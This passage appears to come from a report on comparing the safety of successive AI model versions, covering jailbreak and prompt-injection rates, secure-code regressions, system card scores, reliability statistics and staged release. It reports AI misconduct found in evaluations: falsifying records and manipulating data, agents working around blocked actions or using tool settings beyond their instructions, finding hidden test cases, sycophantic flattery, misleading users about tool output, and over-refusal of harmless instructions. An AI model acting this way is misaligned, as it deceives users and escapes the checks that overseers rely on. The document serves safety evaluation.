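All three runs against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But comparing two models with three runs each cannot give a p-value below 0.10, because six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those are as lopsided as the one Mitra observed. Mitra claimed statistical significance in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the claim in November 2026 after finding a fault in the calculation.

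The original requests may be the stronger evidence for a regression. About 21 of the 400 worked on Gemma 2 and 45 on Gemma 3. If the requests were a random sample, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 500 times. The small model that judged the answers is a weak point, though. A larger model re-examined 46 answers that the small one had called harmful and agreed on only 34. Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and Mitra suspects that this design change disturbed its safety training, but the generations differ in too many other ways for the data to confirm this.

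These three studies cover 16 steps from one model generation to the next. The rate of attacks or misconduct rose in seven and fell in nine, and most of the changes are small enough to be noise. This is compatible with the trend in the robot study, because modest improvements can add up over two years even if any single release may be better or worse than the last. The studies also measure different things. GPT models got steadily better at refusing harmful orders to a robot, but GPT-5.5 falsified more records under pressure than GPT-5.1 did.

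### More secure code, with old mistakes returning

Even when the user has no bad intent, a coding model can do harm by writing programs that attackers can break into. In an earlier study of three model families, Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer in this respect. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* and got a more favourable result. They gave 32 models from seven families 119 short programming tasks in five languages, collected 100 answers to each, and ran all 380,800 programs against both ordinary tests and attacks.

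In every family, the newest models wrote more programs that both worked and withstood the attack than the first models did. For OpenAI's flagships, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by 17.5 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's, it fell by only 2.7 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could easily be chance.

Among the Google programs that worked, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30%. As a share of all programs, those that worked but were insecure fell only from about 31% to 28%, because the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The first comparison is more relevant to developers who throw away programs that don't run, as most do.

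Some of the newest models make mistakes that their predecessors had stopped making. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with integer overflow, an arithmetic error that attackers can exploit, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of it among the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, is less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined most closely. The evidence for any one weakness is limited, because the 119 tasks are spread over 31 weaknesses, or about four tasks each. A hundred programs for the same task reliably show how a model handles that task, but they are only weak evidence of how it would handle another.

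### Gains and losses in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Most scores in these reports are the share of responses that a grading model classifies as safe. The table shows selected scores, including the clearest declines.

| Older model | Newer model | Test | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Known jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.878 |
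| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Known jailbreaks | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Prompt injection through connected services | 0.998 | 0.963 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Long conversations about self-harm | 0.977 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Avoiding destructive actions | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Long conversations about self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |
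| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Prompt injection by an automated attacker | 0.962 | 0.998 |

GPT-5.2 came in two versions, and only the faster one, Instant, got worse at resisting jailbreaks. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. After investigating, OpenAI attributed some of the errors to faults in the grader and judged the rest to be a real regression on requests for help with illicit activities. It did not publish how many errors had each cause, so the size of the regression is unknown. GPT-5.2 Instant still did better than an October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, which had an unsafe rate of 15.0%.

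In samples of real traffic, GPT-5.2 Thinking misled the user, for instance about what a tool had returned, in 1.6% of responses, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But it did worse when OpenAI asked questions about images and left the images out. If the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking invented an answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

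OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score for hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868. The apparent failures turned out to be translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. OpenAI describes most of the model's other losses on disallowed content as statistically insignificant. GPT-5.5 also improved at undoing its own changes to files without touching the user's, from an 18% success rate to 52%.

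OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT's standard models, describes statistically significant regressions on self-harm, sexual content and gore. OpenAI released the update anyway. The company relies on a separate filter to keep graphic sexual content from users, and it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tested the model on live traffic. The same model made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant.

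GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the strongest case for an upgrade in this series. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every standard safety test, apart from an insignificant loss on hateful images. In simulated office work, the share of tasks with a harmful side effect, such as an unauthorised purchase, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. When the software blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Gray Swan, an outside company, estimated that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

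### Scores that cannot be compared

OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, and that only safety scores within one table are comparable. In the April 2026 report, GPT-5.5 scored 0.846 on violent content and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.800, so GPT-5.5 was the safer of the two on the same test. A customer who instead compared GPT-5.5's score with the 0.930 that GPT-5.1 Thinking received in the December 2025 report would wrongly see a serious regression.

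Developers sometimes drop a test entirely. GPT-5.2 Instant did badly on a jailbreak test that OpenAI replaced before launching GPT-5.4. OpenAI wanted a harder test in which the attacker adapts over several turns. The change makes sense, but readers can't track the old regression through later reports. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had also dropped two prompt-injection tests on which recent models scored almost perfectly. A developer could avoid such gaps by running both the old and new tests for one generation.

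Whether a successor looks less safe depends as much on which version of the older model it is compared with as on the test. The first GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.839 on long conversations about self-harm, and an update in June raised this to 0.967. The August GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, a clear improvement on the first version but a clear regression from the updated one. OpenAI took the comparison values in its main GPT-5.6 report from recent snapshots of older models, so customers who still use an earlier snapshot can't use those values to tell what would change. Reports also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates involving GPT-6 Luna for October 2026 alone.

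Tests that developers build from past failures can make a new model look safer than its predecessor even when it isn't. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 5% of prompts, but to different ones. If a developer tests both on the prompts the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%. Real tests are less extreme because they pool failures from several models, but they still favor the new model. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests for Astra from attacks designed to defeat earlier GPT models, and notes that lower scores for those models were to be expected.

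Mitra found that attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, while replayed attacks evolved against the other Gemma generations succeeded on it only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. Someone who had tested Gemma 3 only with the attacks that worked on Gemma 2 would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to under 7% and reported an improvement. A fair comparison therefore gives the attacker the same time and tools against each model.

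### Why safety gets lost

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and any further training changes the same parameters. If the new examples contain no harmful requests, the model isn't rewarded for continuing to refuse them. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless instructions could make it comply with harmful requests more often. In 2025, Xie, Song and Luo turned this effect into an attack that needs only ten harmless examples.

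Further training often makes a model less safe, but not always. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models that other developers had adapted to medicine with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the 14 had lower violation rates after the medical training. The average rate fell by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The results differed consistently between projects. The UltraMedical models all became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. Many of the general-purpose models were so unsafe that they had little safety to lose, so the study can't show how medical training would affect a well-protected model.

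Prompting does little to make up for lost safety training. Nakao and Takemoto modified the prompts of the 17 least safe models to include reminders to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one model began to refuse 96% of harmless instructions.

A successor can also become less safe when its developer tries to improve something else. Among the seven Claude models in the robot study, those with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions (a correlation of −0.89), and the Gemini models showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless instructions. A developer who responds to complaints about such refusals may make the model less safe, and one who rewards answers that users like may train the model to flatter them, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

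The missing-image result is another example of competing goals. OpenAI attributes it partly to the model following instructions more strictly, since "only output an integer" leaves no room to say that the image is missing. But even when the prompt allowed a free answer, GPT-5.2 Thinking invented one 54% of the time, compared with 34% for its predecessor, so stricter instruction-following can't be the whole explanation.

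Better training can reduce both violations and needless refusals. Across all 72 models in the robot study, the two were almost unrelated, and OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If a developer changes only how cautious the model is, though, reducing one usually increases the other.

A more capable model can fail in ways that a weaker one would not. One programming task asks for a program that searches a text for a pattern supplied by the user. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small language for describing text. This makes the program more powerful but less secure, because an attacker can write a pattern that keeps the computer busy almost indefinitely.

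Agents show the same effect. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and found that the larger one read the source code of its tools, discovered settings the instructions hadn't mentioned, and used them to reach its target. The smaller one only ran the tools and reported the result.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news report, describes a related problem in measuring how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. The evaluator METR estimated 11.3 hours if it counted shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

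These results do not show that larger models are generally less safe. The larger gpt-oss model misbehaved in ten cases where the smaller one had not, and behaved well in four where the smaller one had misbehaved, but this difference could be due to chance. In the Qwen family, the larger model was safer in 13 cases and the smaller one in only one, which is very unlikely to be chance. Greater capability gives a model the opportunity to misbehave, but its training largely determines whether it does.

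### What an average hides

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 scores the Instant models on 11 kinds of disallowed content. The unweighted average of these scores barely moved, from 0.922 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.916 for GPT-5.2 Instant, even though the score for conversations about mental health rose from 0.883 to 0.995 and the score for hateful content fell from 0.897 to 0.802. A counselling service and a company that moderates a forum would reach opposite conclusions about the upgrade, so both would need the scores for each kind of content rather than the average.

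A new model can be safer on average than its predecessor but much less safe against one kind of attack. Gemma 4 is the safest Gemma overall, and cybercrime attacks, which succeeded 47% of the time on Gemma 2, almost never work on it. But attacks that ask for misinformation succeeded 17% of the time on Gemma 2 and 53% on Gemma 4. The 53% figure varied widely between runs, but a news publisher would want to investigate it before upgrading.

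Averages also combine situations that look alike but produce very different results. Two ODCV-Bench scenarios ask an agent to check whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and report the result. The models manipulated the data in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in under 5% when it was for a grant renewal. Nobody would have predicted this difference from the task description. Even a comparison by subject can therefore miss a regression in one use, much as overall accuracy can stay level while negative flips accumulate in one group of cases.

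A release date is useful evidence about safety when a customer has no other information. Based on the robot study's figures, the odds are roughly two to one that the newer of two proprietary models is safer. Direct evidence about the customer's own use should easily outweigh those odds. The letter-sorting company's model can now read accounts and send replies, so the company needs to know how well Haiku 5.5 resists prompt injection and has little reason to care how it scores on gore or harassment. It can run Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 in a test system on letters that contain hidden instructions. The company should write some of these attacks specifically against Haiku 5.5, because using only attacks that once fooled Haiku 4.5 would make its successor look safer than it is.

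## Track record against test results

Suppose Haiku 5.5 passes every test the letter-sorting company has written for it, including letters with hidden instructions. It still lacks Haiku 4.5's record of sorting real letters for months without a serious incident. Engineers who assess software for reactors, aircraft and railways have studied the value of such a record since at least the early 1990s. Most of their results also apply to a trusted model, one that people rely on because it passed its tests and has a record of acceptable use.

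### The rule of three

If a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After n uses without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. According to the tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), showing that software fails on fewer than one use in 1,000 takes 3,000 uses without a failure at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.

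If the incumbent model has been used a million times without a failure, we can put its failure rate below 3 per million. For a successor that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 per 10,000, which is a hundred times as high. The successor may well be safer, but 10,000 tests are too few to show it.

Even a long record proves less than people tend to assume. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a message to a mailing list, Loebl (2013) recalls assessing a company's claim that its software was fit for new American reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years on one machine is about 438,000 hours, which supports a limit of about 7 failures per million hours. The strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, allows fewer than one per 100 million.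 (Running many copies would add up the hours faster.)

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a clean run is likely to last. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further clean period t after a clean period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So a year without failure justifies only 50% confidence in a second, unless there are other reasons to trust the system.

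In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing a popular chatbot to the same standard would require someone to identify the failures among its answers, even though at a billion requests a day it could collect three billion uses in three days.

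### Why a use and a test are not worth the same

The rule of three gives every trial equal weight, but tests are often harder than ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of letters are difficult, that only difficult letters cause serious failures, and that the company tests the successor on 10,000 difficult letters. The incumbent has handled a million ordinary letters, including about 10,000 difficult ones. If neither model fails, the successor's tests provide about as much evidence of reliability as the incumbent's million uses.

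Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe when this kind of argument works. If tᵢ is the share of inputs of type i and qᵢ is the failure rate on that type, the overall failure rate is Σ tᵢqᵢ. A test that gives more weight to the types with high qᵢ will overestimate the failure rate in ordinary use, which errs on the safe side. But the inputs within each type must still resemble real ones, or the qᵢ will change. Difficult letters from the company's own archive meet this condition better than invented ones.

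Unnoticed failures make a track record less informative. If customers report only 1% of serious failures, a million uses without a complaint imply a failure rate below 3 / (0.01 × 1,000,000), or 3 per 10,000. Ten thousand tests would give the same limit if somebody checked every answer and found no failures. Ladkin and Littlewood require that operators detect every failure, including those that another fault hides. The letter-sorting company comes fairly close, because departments send back letters they should not have received. Users of a chat assistant, however, may praise bad advice because it is pleasant.

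The third condition is that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on "identical" rather than "similar", and give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Past records contain no such inputs and show no failures, but a new customer whose data include the combination will see failures. Jailbreaks pose the same problem, since a million polite requests are no evidence about a wording that nobody has tried.

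What counts as one use also matters. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between one software reset and the next as a single input. On that basis, a chat conversation is one use, however many replies it contains, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations never fully resets. If a million requests come from a few customers who send nearly the same text each time, the effective number of uses is also far below a million.

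### How much of a record carries over

IEC 61508 lets engineers use a component that was not developed to the standard if they can show that it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, which includes hours of use, a formal system for telling dangerous failures from safe ones, a clearly comparable application and a history of firmware revisions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) offers this route for software only at the two lowest of the four safety levels.

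Salako and colleagues read the standard as accepting a track record only from an identical system under identical conditions, and object that this discards useful evidence, because small changes seldom ruin a system. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* is a little more lenient, accepting conditions that are "sufficiently close" if analysis and tests cover the difference. Under either reading, Haiku 4.5's record could not count for Haiku 5.5, and part of it could no longer count for Haiku 4.5 itself after the company let it read accounts and send replies.

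Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that using the old system's record as a starting estimate for its successor, then adding the new tests, gives over-optimistic results even when the successor is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10 uses or one in 1,000, and the new system's is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 1,000. After 100 clean tests of the new system, an analyst who started from the old system's odds would expect 1.0 failures per 1,000 uses, but the right answer is 3.6. The estimates differ because 100 clean tests easily rule out a failure rate of one in 10 but not one in 100.

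Their more cautious approach starts from the operator's confidence, c, that the successor is no worse, and assumes the least favourable possibility for the rest. If the incumbent's failure rate is p, the successor's expected rate before any tests could be as high as

1 − c(1 − p).

With p at 3 per million and c at 95%, the worst-case probability of failure is about 5%, because there is a 5% chance that the model might fail every time. Ten thousand failure-free tests drawn from ordinary use reduce this to 4.9 per million. If c is only 56%, the same tests reduce it to 26 per million. In the safety comparisons between successive generations, nine of 16 steps (56%) were improvements, so an operator would need specific evidence to justify a c of 95%.

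Sometimes a successor needs more testing than the original did. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a self-driving car whose first version needs 69 million miles without a death to support a certain safety claim. The second version needs 170 million, although the assessor is 80% confident that it is safer. It needs more because the assessor knows only that it is probably an improvement, whereas the first version came with evidence that its designers had met their goal. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that repeating such trials for every version seems impractical for cars that change constantly.

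### The argument for keeping the incumbent

The argument has five premises, each open to objection.

1. The incumbent has handled many real cases with few serious failures. The cases must all belong to the same version, though. A record that spans several snapshots under one product name is weaker evidence about the latest.
2. Somebody would have noticed the failures that matter. This is plausible for misdirected letters and doubtful for medical or personal advice.
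3. Future use will resemble past use. It often does in steady office work, but attackers and new permissions can make an old safety record worthless within weeks.
4. The successor may have rare, serious faults that its tests could not reveal. This is hard to dispute. Littlewood and Strigini add that frequent faults show up first, so those still hidden in an old system are probably rare. In one set of data they cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years. Nobody removes faults from a frozen model, but its users do learn to work around the common ones.
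5. The successor's advantages are worth less than that risk. An operator who can limit the damage from a new fault, for example by having staff check the first few thousand results, has less reason to accept this premise.

The argument is strong for a model that does steady work and whose failures are rare, serious and obvious. It is weak for the bank's fraud model, which makes mistakes on 2.6% of purchases. A good test on ten thousand labelled purchases can measure that error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, so years of history add little.

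### The argument for replacing it

The opposing argument also has five premises.

1. The tests resemble the intended use. A supplier's benchmarks rarely do, but an operator can build tests from its own recent cases.
2. The successor does clearly better on them, and no worse on the cases that could cause serious harm. An average score cannot establish the second half.
3. The incumbent's record no longer describes its present situation, or the incumbent is already failing. If so, keeping it is also a gamble. A filter or a narrower set of permissions may still be enough to deal with the problem.
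4. A fault in the successor would come to light before it did much harm. This holds for frequent, visible faults and fails for rare or irreversible ones.
5. The supplier's earlier upgrades went well. Littlewood and Strigini show how little this proves. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good upgrades give 86%, and even that assumes the next one is similar.

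It is usually better to let a new model build up a record while little depends on it, because if operators required a long record before accepting any successor, no successor could ever build one.

### From test suite to full release

The usual release process exposes the successor to progressively more real use.

The first test is a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that every new version must pass. These are typically past incidents and important tasks that the current model handles correctly. The suite takes few resources to run and catches the return of known faults, but it cannot reveal a kind of failure nobody thought to include.

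Next, the operator can run the successor in parallel with the incumbent, often called shadow mode. Both models receive the same live requests, so the test inputs are realistic, but users see only the incumbent's answers. This also reduces labelling. If the models agree on 9,700 of 10,000 letters, the operator needs to label only the other 300 to find out which model makes fewer errors. Shadow mode cannot show how people react to the new answers, and it works poorly for long conversations because the user's second message responds to what the incumbent wrote. The operator must also block any real actions by the shadow model, or it might send a customer a second reply.

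In a staged release, a small share of users then gets the successor. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the successor. A fault that spoils one answer in 1,000 would appear about ten times on the first day, compared with 1,000 times in a full release. But a fault that occurs once in a million requests would need three million requests, or 300 days at this stage, to have a 95% chance of appearing even once.

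*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a rule by Bishop and colleagues that bases each expansion on a cautious estimate of the chance that the next period will pass without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's simpler formula gives a 50% chance of no failures in a stage as large as all the failure-free use before it, and a 90% chance in a stage one ninth that size. Small stages limit how often a failure happens before the operator can stop, but they do not make a failure less likely over the whole release.

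During a staged release, the operator can run a comparison test, or A/B test, which assigns users to the two models at random. A test that finds no significant difference is not enough to approve the successor, because a small test will seldom find one. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the successor. The operator first chooses a margin, Δ, the largest increase in failures that would be acceptable, and approves the successor only if

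(new failure rate − old failure rate) + 1.96 × standard error < Δ.

Suppose Δ is 0.5 percentage points, and that in 10,000 trials each, the incumbent fails 100 times and the successor 115 times. The difference is 0.15 points with a standard error of 0.146. The upper confidence limit is therefore 0.44 points, which is below Δ, so the successor passes. With the same rates in 2,000 trials each (20 failures against 23), the upper limit is 0.79 points and the successor does not pass, even though the difference is far from statistically significant.

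The number of trials needs planning in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

trials per model. Giving both models the same requests can reduce this. If half of the incumbent's failures recur in the successor, about 4,700 shared requests are enough. For rare failures the numbers become impractical, since detecting a rise from 3 to 6 per million takes nearly eight million trials per model. A comparison test therefore cannot replace the incumbent's record on rare, serious failures.

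Margins can also add up. If five successive updates each pass with a failure rate 0.5 percentage points higher than the last, the rate rises from 1% to 3.5%. Comparing every update with the same reference model prevents this.

The last method is rollback, returning users to the previous version. It works only if the operator has kept that version ready to run, has decided beforehand what would trigger a return, and measures the right things.

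### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, passed through most of these steps and still went wrong. OpenAI published two accounts. Willison (2025) called the short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin" but compared the longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of an outage. Most of the detail comes from the second account.

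The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them). The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

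The results of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The tests that could block a release on safety grounds dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

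When the numbers conflicted with the testers' impressions, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the training had rewarded answers that users rated highly and the A/B test measured, among other things, those same ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. Adding more users to the test would have made the result more precise without removing this bias.

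The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The release had reached all users before OpenAI recognised the fault. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but only if OpenAI had also been checking for flattery.

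OpenAI then changed its process in several ways:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, can now block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions and against good A/B results.
- Tests for sycophancy became part of the release process, and OpenAI promised broader tests of whether models follow its published principles.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
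- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

The first account also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, since the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back a model changes its future answers but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if its replies had led even one in 100,000 of them to do something rash, 5,000 people would have been affected in a week. If one of them had resigned from a job or broken off contact with a relative with the model's encouragement, restoring the old version would not have reversed it. Rollback does not undo an agent's actions either. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but cannot recall private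 data that the agent has sent to a stranger.

After a rollback, an assistant with memory may still keep notes from conversations with the faulty version, and the thumbs-up ratings that users gave to flattering answers stay in the feedback data. The next model may learn from those ratings unless the developer removes them. Rolling back also restores the old version's weaknesses, including any security hole the update had closed.

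OpenAI could return to the earlier version within days because it still had that version and controlled the service. It has since retired GPT-4o. A customer who finds a serious fault in a new model after the supplier has retired the old one cannot roll back.

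## Which changes call for a new approval

A model usually needs approval before it goes into serious use, whether from a bank's validation team, a medical regulator, or a committee at the company that built it. The approvers judge that one version of the model will do well enough under certain conditions. Their approval can lapse if the model changes, through retraining or a switch to a successor, or if the conditions change. When the letter-sorting company let Haiku 4.5 read accounts and send replies, the old approval no longer covered what the model was doing, although its parameters were the same.

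Rules for new versions are easy to write because each version has a release date, but conditions often change gradually and without announcement. US bank regulators focus mostly on changed conditions, the medical regulator's change plans cover changes to the model, and AI companies' safety frameworks cover both.

### Banks choose their own thresholds

On April 17, 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, contains no numerical error limits and no fixed interval for validation. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. If a model's results stay outside them, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model, or add an overlay.

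An overlay corrects the model's output from outside, for example by adding a margin to every predicted loss. Recalibration changes how scores translate into probabilities, like the correction for a new flu prevalence. Redevelopment means rebuilding the model. The choice depends on the bank's policy for models that deteriorate.

The guidance also recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. A bank that extends a model to a new use should analyse that use and review its controls. If a model is too minor to need much oversight, the bank should still watch for conditions that would make the model important.

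Suppose the bank with the fraud model has set its threshold at an error rate of 3.3%. A rise from 2.6% to 3.8% would breach it, whether the cause is more online purchases or new fraud tactics. Redeveloping the model would help only against the new tactics. If online purchases are harder to judge, the bank would do better to have staff check the doubtful ones or to raise the threshold. SR 26-2 permits all of these responses, so the bank has to work out the cause itself to choose among them.

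A threshold on error can also miss staleness. When the fraudsters switched to a scheme that left clearer traces, the old model's error did not rise, so a threshold would not have flagged the model as stale. The guidance does mention new data and new modelling approaches as factors in how often to monitor, which gives a careful bank some reason to look for a better model.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

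The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's fraud model but not an assistant built on Haiku 4.5, even if the assistant makes more consequential decisions. Banks have to control such systems through their general risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, but that request would not itself set a rule for when to revalidate an assistant.

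### Change plans in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before their makers can sell them, including some software. A later change to the software can require a new submission, which makes regular retraining cumbersome. Congress wrote an alternative into law in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its marketing submission, and the FDA authorises them in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance of August 2025, recommends three parts:

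- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, validate and release them;
- an assessment of their impact.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary of the December 2024 version, changes under a plan should preserve the device's intended use. If the software updates itself, the plan should set limits on what the software can change and state how often it will update. The maker should tell users on the label that the device has a plan, and revise the label as it makes the changes.

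Suppose a company sells a model that warns staff in adult intensive care when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model once a year on recent records, with the same inputs, type of output and type of patient. The protocol requires the company to test the retrained model on patients whose records it has not used for training. The share of deteriorating patients that the model catches may fall by at most three percentage points, judged by the lower 95% confidence limit, and there is a separate limit on false alarms. The impact assessment addresses the risk that the alerts have changed the records, and explains how the company will select training cases so that the model does not learn from that effect.

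In the first year's test, 1,000 patients deteriorated. The authorised model caught 900 of them and the retrained one catches 905. The difference is 0.5 points in favour of the new model. If we treat the two results as independent, which is cautious when both models see the same patients, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The lower limit is then

0.5 − 1.96 × 1.3 ≈ −2.1 points,

which is within the permitted fall of three. If false alarms also stay within their limit, the company can release the model without a new submission. Had the retrained model caught only 880 patients, the lower limit would have been about −4.7 points, and the company would have had to keep the old model or try again.

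Suppose the company also trains the model to recommend a dose of a blood-pressure drug. This might alter very few parameters, but it changes the intended use from warning staff to advising on treatment. It needs a new submission because the FDA has never seen evidence that the doses are safe. Adding a new make of bedside monitor may not need one. Ropes & Gray report that a plan may include some changes of this kind, such as specifying use with an additional device, but the company must have described the change beforehand.

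A change plan covers only what the maker intends to do. If a hospital cuts its staff and nurses stop checking the alerts, the alerts become more dangerous, but the plan does not apply because the model has not changed. The protocol can also go out of date. A test set from 2026 may not represent patients in 2030, so a retrained model could keep passing the test and still work poorly for them. The maker can reduce this problem by committing to fresh test data for each retraining. Ropes & Gray also caution that a plan takes a lot of work up front and may not bring changes to market faster.

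### What makes AI companies reassess a model

AI companies write their own rules for frontier models, called safety frameworks, and largely decide for themselves whether a model complies. The frameworks deal with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on periodic reports. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or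 of automating AI research.

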